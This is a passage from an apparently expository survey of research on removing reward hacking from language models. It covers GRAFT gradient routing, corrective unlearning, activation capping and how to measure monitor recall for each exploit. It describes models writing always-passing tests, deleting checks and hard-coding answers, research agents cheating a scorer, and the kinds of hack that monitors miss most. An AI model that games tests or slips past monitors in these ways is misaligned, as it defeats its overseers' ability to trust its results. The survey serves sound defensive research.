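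Anthropic now calls leaving out the environments a mistake. In later tests, it measured biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify an action, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. A checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning averaged about 5.2. Continuing training from that checkpoint with more alignment environments lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Alignment environments can therefore improve a partly trained model, though biased reasoning differs from reward hacking, and other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

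AI agents may be able to design such corrections themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. An agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. It couldn't copy behavior from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it significantly reduced general abilities. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

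share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Anthropic's summary of the study gives results from 26% to 96%, depending on the problem. The best method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But when agents optimized for only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize. Corrective training built around the one exploit an audit happened to find could have the same weakness.

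Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to correct all ten problems at once in an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, not much less than the three days of training that Anthropic gave up in February. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and gave the checkpoint an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. These scores came from Petri, an automated audit that places a model in simulated scenarios. Sonnet 5 had also used Petri to choose among its solutions, so the result may overstate the improvement outside that audit.

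This is promising for corrective training in general, but it doesn't test repairing a reward-hacked model. The checkpoint hadn't yet received most of its alignment training, and nobody had selected it for having learned to hack. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would do next after correcting a model mid-run. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to get another chance at a high score.

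Evidence from a model that had learned to hack is less encouraging. In the 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, further training on human feedback only partly corrected the model. The Decoder reported that it appeared aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming contexts. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the repair had worked.

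## Removing the exploit from the model's weights

A rollback also erases everything useful the model learned after the checkpoint, and corrective training has to overcome what the model learned from the missed hacks. The developer could instead find the weights that produce the exploit and remove only those. This might not require a complete list of hacks. If always-passing tests, deleted checks and hard-coded answers rely on some of the same weights, the developer could use a few known hacks to find them, and removing them would stop the unknown hacks too. If the missed hacks rely on different weights, the developer will find the wrong ones by studying the known hacks.

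Some of these methods must be set up before training because they control where the model stores what it learns from flagged episodes. Others are applied to a trained model, using a partial list of bad data. The most direct tests on reward hacking have used the first type.

### Training hacks into removable parameters

In ordinary training, each episode's update can change every trainable weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to restrict these updates. The developer assigns each piece of training data to a region of the network, and a mask blocks its update everywhere else. Ward and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning on language models and called their version GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning).

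They freeze the original weights and add two equally large sets of new neurons, called adapters, to every layer. The retain adapter should learn the intended task, and the forget adapter should learn the hacks. In Qwen3-8B, the two adapters together had about 57 million parameters, or 0.7% of the model. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The model attempts the target tasks with both adapters switched on.
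2. It also attempts tasks from an anchor environment, ideally one without exploits, with only the retain adapter switched on.
3. A monitor flags hacked episodes among the attempts at the target tasks. The flags don't change any rewards.
4. Flagged episodes update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
5. Unflagged episodes update both adapters.
6. Anchor episodes update only the retain adapter.

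After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and deploys the model with the retain adapter alone.

Without the doubling in step 4, the monitor would in effect penalize the episodes it flags. A flagged episode changes one adapter instead of two, so training would reinforce it only about half as much as an unflagged one, and the model would drift toward hacks that the monitor misses. The model attempts all the target tasks with the forget adapter switched on, so without the anchor tasks, training would never directly improve the version of the model that the developer plans to deploy.

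GRAFT takes about as much computation as ordinary training with adapters of the same size. But it can't help with an exploit that an audit finds after the run unless the developer rolls back to an earlier checkpoint and repeats the training with the adapters in place.

### The group of eight under GRAFT

GRAFT changes the formula for the advantage slightly. The mean comes from the unflagged episodes only, while the standard deviation still comes from the whole group:

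A = (r − mean of unflagged rewards) / sd of all rewards

In the group of eight, the six unflagged episodes have a mean reward of 2/6 ≈ 0.33, and the standard deviation of all eight rewards is 0.5. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.33) / 0.5 ≈ +1.33, and each failure gets −0.67.

| Episodes | Number | Advantage | Push on the retain adapter | Push on the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hacks | 2 | +1.33 | none | +2.67 |
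| Missed hack | 1 | +1.33 | +1.33 | +1.33 |
| Honest solution | 1 | +1.33 | +1.33 | +1.33 |
| Failures | 4 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The retain adapter gets almost the same update as a model whose developer discards the flagged episodes. Discarding gave the missed hack and the honest solution +1.41 each and the failures −0.71, and GRAFT gives each of them 94% of that. The difference is larger on hard problems. In the earlier group of 16, with ten hacks and six failures, the monitor caught nine hacks. The one it missed gets +2.45 after discarding and +1.77 under GRAFT.

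Training still reinforces the missed hack as strongly as the honest solution, so these numbers alone give no reason to expect GRAFT to work much better than discarding. Any large benefit must come from the forget adapter, which has already learned to hack and is switched on while the model attempts the tasks.

### An 8B model with a partly blind monitor

Ward and colleagues first tested GRAFT on Countdown, using the monitor that caught every always-passing test and no other hack. They trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps and ran GRAFT eight times and each alternative three times. The anchor tasks were LeetCode programming problems.

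With both adapters on, the trained model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38% of episodes. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the combined rate of all hacks was about 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the game without any exploits, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had at the start. Hacks that the monitor couldn't detect didn't become more common during training.

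The alternatives did worse in different ways:

- Without any intervention, two of the three runs collapsed, and the model became much worse at the actual game.
- With a reward penalty, the model switched to removing the check on the integers, so a developer relying on the monitor would see no hacks at all. When Ward and colleagues simulated a developer choosing among the alternatives by visible reward and flagged hacks, the winner was a penalized model that hacked in 28% of episodes.
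- Inoculation prompting reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT. The same was true of preventative steering, which adds a hacking-related pattern to the model's activations during training and leaves it out afterwards.
- A control run had both adapters but let every episode update both of them. After the researchers deleted one adapter, the model still hacked in about 22% of episodes, so the routing was essential.

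GRAFT's lead over inoculation prompting depended on the environment. When only half of the prompts allowed hacking, the two methods did equally well at preventing hacks and at solving problems.

Ward and colleagues also tested whether the forget adapter's hacking extended to LeetCode problems in which the model could edit the tests. With both adapters on, the model hacked in about 40% of episodes, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly hard-coded the expected answers, which is impossible in Countdown. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 10%. This supports the view that different hacks can share weights, but the effect was limited. In four of five other variants, whose prompts differed more from those used in training, the adapter raised hacking by no more than about 2 percentage points.

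### Six small environments and weaker monitors

Ward and colleagues then trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in six simple environments. In one of them, the model answers questions such as what color a banana is. It earns 1 point for the right answer and, if the question is about color, 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed".

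Penalizing or discarding flagged episodes almost eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect, but hacks it couldn't detect became common. In the banana example, the penalized model consistently added "indeed". With GRAFT, the model used both kinds of hack during training, and deleting the forget adapter suppressed both. The resulting model hacked less than those trained with any other method tested, and still did better at the tasks than before training.

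Two features of the setup favor GRAFT. Ward and colleagues tuned the environments so that penalties would fail, so the results can't show how often penalties fail in practice. They also had no separate anchor environments here, so for the anchor episodes they used the same tasks with a penalty on flagged hacks. This means the retain adapter learned partly from a penalty. Without anchor episodes, task performance fell to almost zero in two of the six environments and below that of the untrained model in a third environment.

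In an appendix, they weakened the monitor further. It had previously caught every hack of the kinds it recognized, but now it flagged each of these with a probability of 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1, and it still missed every other kind. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at all three probabilities, and often reduced hacking considerably even at 0.1. However, the resulting model often did worse at the actual task than a penalized one. A developer with a poor monitor may therefore have to choose between a model that hacks less and one that is more capable.

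These results also depend on which hacks the monitor can detect. Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in three environments. In two of them, the hacking rate with GRAFT stayed close to zero. In the third, an addition task where extra words also earned points, the model hacked about 60% of the time. The forget adapter evidently hadn't learned enough from the hacks it was trained on to cover the rest.

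### A 32B model with a fifth of the hacks labeled

The largest experiment used supervised training. Ward and colleagues collected long coding episodes from other models, and half of the episodes contained reward hacking. They labeled a random 20% of the hacks and left the rest mixed in with the honest episodes, so hacks made up about 44% of the unlabeled data. This corresponds to an audit with 20% recall and no false alarms.

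They trained Qwen3-32B on this data. Labeled hacks updated only the forget adapter, a random 1% of the unlabeled episodes updated only the retain adapter, and all other episodes updated both. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with flawed scoring, with and without an instruction to look for ways around the intended solution.

With the instruction, the GRAFT model didn't hack on any of the 99 tasks, and it solved as many honestly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data (oracle filtering). The oracle-filtered model and the untrained model both hacked on about 30% of tasks. A model trained with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80%.

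Without the instruction, most of these differences disappeared. Hacking stayed below about 5% with every method except two: training on all the data, and discarding only the labeled hacks. The successful methods included gradient ascent, which reverses the update for each labeled hack to make the hack less likely. Ward and colleagues tried it at up to four times the normal strength. The two-adapter model without routing also stayed below 5% and solved more tasks than the GRAFT model.

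The experiment therefore gives good evidence against simply discarding a fifth of the hacks, but weaker evidence that GRAFT is the best alternative. GRAFT's clearest advantage appeared when the prompt explicitly asked for hacking, and Ward and colleagues note that users may not want a model to ignore such a request. They trained only one model per method, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The labels were also a random sample of all hacks, whereas a real monitor tends to miss particular kinds of hack.

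### Why deleting an adapter can remove missed hacks

Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms that could keep the retain adapter from learning the missed hacks:

- **Less exploration.** A model that already earns full reward from flagged hacks gains little by switching to other hacks, so it produces fewer of them. This could explain the Countdown results, in which undetectable hacks never spread.
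- **Inoculation.** If the forget adapter already makes a missed hack likely, training on that hack changes the weights less. An inoculation prompt should work in a similar way, with an instruction in place of the adapter.
- **Absorption.** The forget adapter may already contain features that are useful for hacking. An update on a missed hack could then strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter.

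Reduced exploration can't explain the 32B results, because supervised training uses a fixed set of episodes. Inoculation probably doesn't fully explain them either, because GRAFT did better than a method that trains the forget adapter first and then freezes it.

The best evidence for absorption comes from other work. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applied a form of gradient routing to training from scratch. In one experiment, which removed one of two languages from a small model, unlabeled text in the unwanted language mostly changed the parameters set aside for removal. When some labels were wrong, the method also removed the unwanted knowledge better than filtering did. But Ward and colleagues didn't see such a clear separation in their own exploratory experiments, and they consider the evidence for absorption weak.

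GRAFT can also fail if the model with both adapters hacks in every training episode, because it then never produces an honest solution for the retain adapter to learn from. This happened in a variant of a sorting task, where the model copied out the unsorted list even on prompts that didn't reward copying. A penalty did slightly better there because it changed what the model tried. Honest episodes update both adapters, so useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter, and the developer then deletes them along with the hacks. False alarms add to this loss, because an honest episode that the monitor flags by mistake updates only the forget adapter.

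All the monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with known blind spots, and Ward and colleagues didn't test a language model as the monitor. Each task in these experiments took a single response, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

### Corrective unlearning

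If no adapters were in place during training, the developer has to work with the finished model. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, defined this problem for cases where only part of the corrupted data is known. Earlier research on unlearning mostly dealt with privacy, where a person asks a company to delete specific data and the list is complete by definition. Here, the main variable is the share of corrupted examples that the developer has identified:

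α = identified corrupted examples / all corrupted examples

The recall of the audit, α, is the fraction of the corrupted examples that it identified. An unlearning method receives the trained model, the training data and the identified examples, and returns a corrected model. Goel and colleagues judge the method by the corrected model's accuracy on the kind of input that the corruption affects and its accuracy on everything else. Even when α is small, a good method returns a model with nearly the same accuracy on both as one trained without any corrupted data.

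They tested this on image classifiers with two kinds of corruption. In the first, they added a small patch of white pixels to 1% of the training images and gave them all the same label, so the model learned to predict that label whenever the patch was present. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They varied α from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

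The most obvious repair is to delete the identified examples and retrain from scratch. With the swapped labels, this worked better the more examples had been identified. With the white patch, it brought no improvement until at least 80% had been identified. In one dataset, the corrupted 1% of images came to 500, so finding 80% of them would still leave 100 in the training data, which can be enough to teach the model the same rule again. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise reports that existing methods deteriorate rapidly when developers have identified less than 80% of the corrupted data.

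Retraining from scratch takes far more compute than a rollback, but it still fails when some of the hacked episodes haven't been found, because the model learns the exploit again from the ones left in the data. A rollback would fail for the same reason if the flawed environments stayed in training. Methods that fine-tune the existing model on the remaining data have this weakness too. Goel and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods shouldn't aim to imitate retraining when the list of bad data is incomplete.

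### Shrinking the weights that matter most to the hacks

One method in their comparison did work with a short list. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, proposed changing individual weights directly. Selective synaptic dampening has two steps:

1. For each weight, measure how sensitive the model's error is to that weight, once on the identified bad examples and once on the other training data. Dividing the first value by the second gives the weight's relative importance to the bad examples.
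2. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, shrink the weight by dividing it by an amount proportional to the ratio.

The model doesn't train on the remaining data afterwards, so the missed examples can't restore what the method removed. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, dampening removed the effect of the white patch when they had identified only 10% of the corrupted images. Accuracy on other images fell by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another. With the swapped labels, dampening didn't help at any value of α.

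Goel and colleagues looked at the ratios to find out why. With the white patch, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important for the corrupted images as for the others. With the swapped labels, no weight's ratio reached 200, and the effect was spread over many weights. Dampening can remove a behavior that depends on a few specialized weights, but not one that is mixed in with ordinary knowledge.

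Replacing a test file may be more like the white patch, since the model can use the same trick on any problem. Flattery or excessive detail may be more like the swapped labels. These experiments didn't include reward hacking, so the comparison is only an analogy.

Later versions do less damage. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percentage points. Its method changes more and more weights until the model stops giving the wrong answers on the identified examples.

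### Adding removable neurons after training

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that the difficulty of a repair depends on both recall, the share of bad examples found, and how regular the corruption is, meaning how much the bad examples have in common. Random wrong labels have almost nothing in common, so missing one does little harm beyond that example. A patch that always leads to the same wrong answer is highly regular, and a few missed examples are enough to teach the model the whole pattern. By this reasoning, retraining on a filtered log should be most likely to fail for a simple exploit that works everywhere, but the same regularity should also make the exploit easier to locate from a few examples.

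REM resembles GRAFT but adds the removable part after training:

1. Add new neurons to the finished model.
2. Train the original part to stop giving the identified bad answers, without using any other data. This also damages its general accuracy.
3. Repair the accuracy by training on the full dataset with the new neurons switched on. The identified bad examples all use the same path through these neurons, which should draw the corruption there instead of back into the original weights.
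4. Delete the new neurons.

Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on three kinds of corruption, with between 10% and 100% of the bad examples identified. On average, the repaired classifier correctly classified 81% of the corrupted images, compared with 54% after retraining without the identified examples and 35% with no repair. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 90% with REM, with retraining and with no repair. The experiments covered only small image classifiers, so they don't show whether a language model's exploits would move into new neurons in the same way.

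### Five percent of the bad data

The lowest figure comes from *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Its method, Cognac, works on graph neural networks, which classify an item partly by the items linked to it. Such a network might classify a scientific paper partly by the papers it cites. The researchers corrupted the training data by swapping labels between two classes or adding false links between them.

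Cognac alternates between two procedures. The first alters the features of the known bad items and finds the linked items whose model outputs change most. It then moves the model's internal representations of those linked items away from the bad ones and closer to their other neighbors. The second trains the model against the known wrong labels while still training on the remaining data.

The repair recovered most of the lost accuracy even with only 5% of the corrupted items identified. It usually beat retraining without those items and took about an eighth of the computation. In one comparison, it raised accuracy on the two affected classes from 44% to 79%, while a model trained on fully correct data reached 90%. It also lowered accuracy on the other classes from 90% to 82%.

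Cognac can work from such a short list because it uses the links between items to find where the damage has spread. It assumes that linked items are usually similar, and it needs the known items to be representative of the rest. Episodes in a training log have no such links. A developer could try connecting episodes that come from the same environment or produce similar activations, but Kolipaka and colleagues didn't test this, and hacks that share neither would remain unconnected.

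### Forgetting and recovery in language models

Tests on language models show that removing a bad behavior doesn't automatically restore the good one. *RESTOR* (2024) started with Llama-3 8B, which correctly answered about 66% of questions about 50 well-known people. Further training on 3,000 passages containing false statements about them reduced this to as little as 44%. *RESTOR* then tested whether three unlearning methods could undo the damage.

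Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 38%. A second method, which pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from those of the corrupted model, left accuracy at about 45%. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which REM also uses in its second step, restored it to 64%. NPO used no correct facts, so the original knowledge must still have been in the model.

The difference between NPO and gradient ascent lies in how hard they push. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to a piece of bad text, and p₀ the probability it gave before unlearning. For a setting β, which controls how quickly the push fades, NPO minimizes

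loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The strength of its push against the text is then

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This equals 1 at the start, when p = p₀. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before. Gradient ascent, by contrast, keeps pushing at full strength on text the model has already stopped producing, which can damage other knowledge.

One test covered the questions whose answers the false passages had changed from right to wrong. NPO recovered the correct answer in 73% of cases. Gradient ascent did so in 21%, and in 66% it replaced the false answer with another wrong one.

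When the researchers corrupted the model more broadly, by inserting five people's names into unrelated articles, accuracy on questions about those people fell from 67% to 31%. No method, including NPO, raised it above about 32%. In the main experiments, the researchers also gave the methods all of the corrupting passages (100% recall), so the results are better evidence about recovering lost abilities than about working from a partial list.

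Gradient ascent can do better in other settings. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses it to repair models that summarize text, taking at most 50 small steps and returning to the previous checkpoint if summary quality drops too far. Measured quality fell very little. However, the method assumes that the model predicts poisoned examples clearly better or worse than the others. This is doubtful for reward hacks, because a model trained by reinforcement learning generates both its hacks and its honest solutions, and so gives both a high probability.

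*RapidUn* (2025) also addresses poisoned language models. It takes its bad examples from the poisoned part of the training data and pairs each one with a correct answer to the same prompt. To use this method on a reward-hacked model, a developer would need an honest solution for each flagged episode, as with direct preference optimization. These solutions may be hard to get for problems that the model hacked because it couldn't solve them.

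### Exploits that a large model has already learned

None of these experiments shows that a developer can use a partial list of hacked episodes to remove an exploit from the weights of a large model that learned it through reinforcement learning. GRAFT has to be in place from the start. Corrective unlearning has mostly dealt with planted triggers and wrong labels in image and graph classifiers, and the tests on language models used fixed sets of false or poisoned text.

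Reinforcement learning could make the problem harder, because even a complete list of hacked episodes would leave out the exploit's indirect effects on later honest episodes. A hacked episode can also include a lot of competent work, such as reading the task and writing valid code, and training against the whole episode would weaken those skills too.

The closest evidence comes from changing a trained model's activations while it runs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The model cheated 27% of the time without any special training to hack. The researchers took 24 of its episodes, 19 of which contained passages labeled as hacking, and compared its activations in those passages with its activations when it explicitly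 declined to hack. The difference gave them a direction v in activation space associated with hacking.

One of their methods, activation capping, intervenes only when the activations h go too far in that direction:

new h = h − max(0, v·h − τ) × v

v·h measures how far the activations lie along the direction, and τ is the threshold. Capping doesn't change activations below the threshold, so it leaves most of the model's ordinary work unaffected. It reduced hacking to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. The best result came from a different vector, which the researchers trained to make honest statements more likely and then added at every step of the model's reasoning. With this vector, the model didn't hack in any of the tests and solved 82% of the normal problems, up from 75%.

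The vectors from the coding tasks also reduced reward hacking on questions that didn't involve code, after Meek and colleagues adjusted the thresholds using 91 examples. This is some evidence that developers can use a few known hacks to find a broader behavior. But they tested only one model, mainly on one set of tasks, and a prompt with written principles against reward hacking did almost as well, reducing it to 2%. They expect such a prompt to become less reliable over long tasks. Steering also leaves the exploit in the weights, so the developer has to apply steering wherever the model runs.

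## Whether the missed episodes resemble the ones found

Removing an exploit from the weights can stop missed hacks only if they have something in common with the found ones. The other remedies also depend on this resemblance, to different degrees. A monitor may miss hacks by chance, in which case they resemble the found ones, or because they share a feature it doesn't detect. Two audits with the same recall can therefore differ completely in how closely the missed hacks resemble the found ones.

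### Random and systematic misses

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* distinguishes random from systematic errors in programs that score a model's answers. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct, and systematic if the probability also depends on the problem or on what the model wrote.

The same definition works for monitors. Let r(x) be the probability that the monitor flags a hacked episode with features x, such as the environment, the exploit and the episode's length. Misses are random if r(x) is the same for every x, and systematic if it varies. Overall recall is an average over the exploits that the model uses:

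recall = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Here sₖ is exploit k's share of all hacked episodes, and rₖ is the monitor's recall on that exploit.

Suppose that 18,000 of the 20,000 hacks in the million-episode audit use exploit A and the other 2,000 use exploit B. One monitor catches 90% of each kind of hack. Another catches every hack that uses A and none that use B.

| | Random misses: found | Random misses: missed | Systematic misses: found | Systematic misses: missed |
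|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 16,200 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 0 |
| Exploit B | 1,800 | 200 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total | 18,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |

Both monitors have a recall of 90%, and each misses 2,000 hacks. If the misses are random, they include a small share of the uses of each exploit, and the developer still has plenty of examples of both to study. If the misses are systematic, the monitor misses every use of exploit B, and the developer doesn't know that exploit exists. If the developer then stops exploit A and the model goes on using B, recall falls to zero even though the monitor hasn't changed.

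Most real monitors fall somewhere between these extremes, with high recall on some exploits and low recall on others.

### How training responds to each kind

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested the difference on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. A wrong answer that the scoring program accepts corresponds to a missed hack, since both receive reward they shouldn't. When the program made moderate numbers of random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended at about the same level.

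Systematic errors could do much more damage. In one run, the program accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like code and then make up its output. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it ended with 0.6% of answers correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate program. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic and reached 64.3%.

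The outcome depended largely on how often the model already used the rewarded pattern and whether the pattern tended to accompany correct answers. Patterns that accompanied wrong answers made training collapse if they were common and died out if they were rare. An exploit that is systematically missed will therefore not necessarily spread. When a pattern earned undeserved reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it, so even mediocre recall on exploit B might be enough to contain it.

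A lower error rate didn't guarantee a better result. In another test, the program accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. The researchers then limited it to accepting wrong answers on only one side of the right one, which removed half of the undeserved rewards at the start. The models ended up worse, probably because the errors now pushed them consistently in one direction.

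### What each remedy needs

Penalties work well when misses are random, as with Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors, because every exploit is equally likely to be caught. In the group of eight, a hack earned 1, rescoring it to −1 took away 2 points, and an honest attempt earned 0.2 on average. With random misses and 90% recall, both exploits earn 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average, less than an honest attempt. With systematic misses, exploit A earns −1, but exploit B keeps its full reward of 1, five times the honest average.

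Discarding the episodes that were found has the same weakness, and it doesn't deter hacking. If the misses are random, a tenth of the episodes that would have reinforced each exploit remain, so hacking can still spread, but more slowly. All of exploit B's episodes remain if the misses are systematic.

If the developer will use a log only for supervised training, it matters less whether the missed episodes resemble the ones found. A model may learn about as much hacking from the 1,800 examples of exploit A left in the log by random misses as from 2,000 examples of exploit B. However, the developer knows about A and can test the new model for it.

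Removing reward hacking from the weights needs a different kind of resemblance: the missed exploits must rely on the same weights as the found ones. How similar two exploits look to a monitor doesn't determine whether they do. If the misses are random, this hardly matters, because the found hacks include every exploit. If they are systematic, removal depends on what A and B share inside the model, as in Ward and colleagues' tests of GRAFT with monitors that had deliberate blind spots.

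Rolling back depends least on whether the missed episodes resemble the ones found, because a checkpoint from before both exploits contains neither. Resemblance still matters when the developer chooses the checkpoint and repairs the environments. Exploit B may have started before exploit A, and then a checkpoint that looks clean would already contain B. If the misses are random, 1,800 flagged examples of B would lead reviewers to the flaw behind it, but if they are systematic, reviewers have no examples of B and the flaw stays in training unless the repair for A happens to fix it too.

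### What monitors and reviewers miss

Anthropic's test of a key component of its training monitor gives some idea of which kind of miss is typical for a large AI company. The component reliably detected several datasets used in earlier research to produce emergent misalignment, but it detected only about 90% of the realistic reward hacks often enough to rate them severe.

Apart from the one that an inoculation prompt described as permissible, the remaining hacks mostly looked like poor or incomplete work, not tampering. In one case, the monitor detected the behavior but classified it as inefficiency. These misses are systematic and occur where hacking is hardest to tell from ordinary failure.

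Because the 90% counts hacks rather than episodes, recall, the share of hacked episodes caught, could vary widely. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the episodes for each of nine hacks and 5% for a tenth. If all ten are equally common, recall is 86%. If the tenth accounts for half of all hacked episodes, recall is 50%. Anthropic also tested the monitor on already known hacks, so the result doesn't measure how well it would detect unfamiliar ones.

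Other studies have had similar trouble with hacks that resemble honest work. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) compared attempted exploits with honest failures in which the visible score overstated the agent's progress by the same amount. It evaluated monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest episode, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The main small monitor scored 0.64. The more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.80, but with only 14 exploit episodes, its true value could plausibly range from 0.66 to 0.93.

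A check made of two fixed rules caught every known exploit in that study. Fixed rules are useful for catching known exploits, but they are also prone to the most systematic misses, because an exploit that no rule describes will pass every time.

In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of hacks by agents working in a computer terminal, a monitor based on GPT-5.4 detected 82% of the hacks at a 5% false positive rate when given full transcripts. With less information, its performance fell most on the hacks that closely resembled legitimate work.

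The largest comparison is *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which combined eleven public datasets into one benchmark. It tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 responses from six of these datasets. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 and classified 93% of responses correctly.

That average includes two datasets of long episodes in which an agent uses tools over many turns, as agents do in much of today's reinforcement learning. On these two, the four strongest models that completed the whole test were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their recall was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. A developer who relied on the average would overestimate the monitor's performance on the episodes that are longest and hardest for people to check. Quan and colleagues can't attribute the gap to tool use itself, because the datasets also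 differ in episode length, types of hack, and how their creators produced and labeled the examples.

Accuracy also varied by type of hack. The same four models correctly classified 98% to 100% of the examples in which the hack changed the code that computes the reward. They correctly classified only 54% to 72% of those in which it interfered with the surrounding test system, though there were at most 43 examples of this type. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model overall, showed the opposite pattern, with 58% on the first type and 79% on the second. The developer's choice of monitor therefore partly determines which hacks an audit misses.

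Whether the missed episodes resemble the ones found also depends on the tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained these versions and the original model in coding environments that rewarded hacking, and all of them learned to hack. They tested the models on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. Three Claude models acted as monitors, each with its threshold set for a 2% false positive rate.

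On tasks based on real software repositories, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the hacks by the constitution-trained models. Hacks were harder to recognize on some tasks than on others, and most of the gap came from which tasks the models hacked rather than how discreetly they hacked them. When Khursheed and colleagues looked only at the 70 tasks that every model had hacked, the monitors caught about the same share for each model. The monitors had no part in the training, so penalties for being caught can't have taught the models to hack the tasks where hacks were harder to recognize.

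The study covers one fairly small model and two sets of coding tasks, but it gives a reason not to reuse one model's recall figure for another, even if the monitor, threshold and tasks are the same.

Human reviewers can introduce systematic misses when they dismiss correct flags, as happened at Anthropic, which is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Suppose 20,000 hacks came from 100 flawed environments, with 200 hacks in each, and the monitor caught 90% of the hacks in every environment. If reviewers wrongly dismiss all the flags from five environments, the audit's recall falls only from 90% to 85.5%, but all 1,000 hacks from those five environments stay in training, even though the monitor's misses were random.

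### Measuring recall for each exploit

To find out whether the episodes an audit missed resemble the ones it found, a developer should measure recall separately for each exploit and each environment. The test hacks must come from a source other than the monitor, because the monitor's recall on hacks it flagged is 100% by definition. The developer can have reviewers read a random sample of episodes, have staff write examples, or run a second detector and check how much its flags overlap with the monitor's.

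If misses are random, recall should differ between exploits only by chance. With an overall recall of 90% and 20 independent examples of each exploit, recall for nearly every exploit should lie between 75% and 100%. Recall of 50% on one exploit would be strong evidence of a systematic miss. Even three examples can be informative, since a monitor with random misses would miss all three only once in a thousand cases. But the developer has to allow for the number of exploits tested. With 50 exploits and three examples of each, random misses would cause the monitor to miss all three examples of at least one exploit about 5% of the time.

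The examples should also come from different prompts. *Checking the Checkers* reports a correlation of 0.53 between the errors that answer-checking programs made on eight attempts at the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of this. Ten missed hacks on one prompt are therefore much weaker evidence than ten on different prompts.

The measurement needs to be repeated because the model changes during training. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring a scoring program's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, with separate results for each category. It cites a case outside reinforcement learning in which a scoring program rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. A monitor's recall on each exploit could fall similarly.

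Exploits that nobody has found can't appear in such a breakdown. A developer who trains a monitor on known hacks can roughly estimate how it would handle new ones by leaving each exploit out of training in turn and testing the monitor on it. Quan and colleagues did this with whole datasets, each time training Qwen3.5-4B on five and testing it on the sixth. Its AUROC improved on five of the six, in one case from 0.745 to 0.984, but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other.

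Testing the monitor only on data like its training data would have made it look much more reliable than it was. When Quan and colleagues trained it on all six datasets and tested it on held-back examples from them, its AUROC was 0.997. On multiple-choice examples of reward hacking, a format it hadn't trained on, its AUROC was 0.445, which is worse than guessing.

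## How much undetected hacking is enough to generalize

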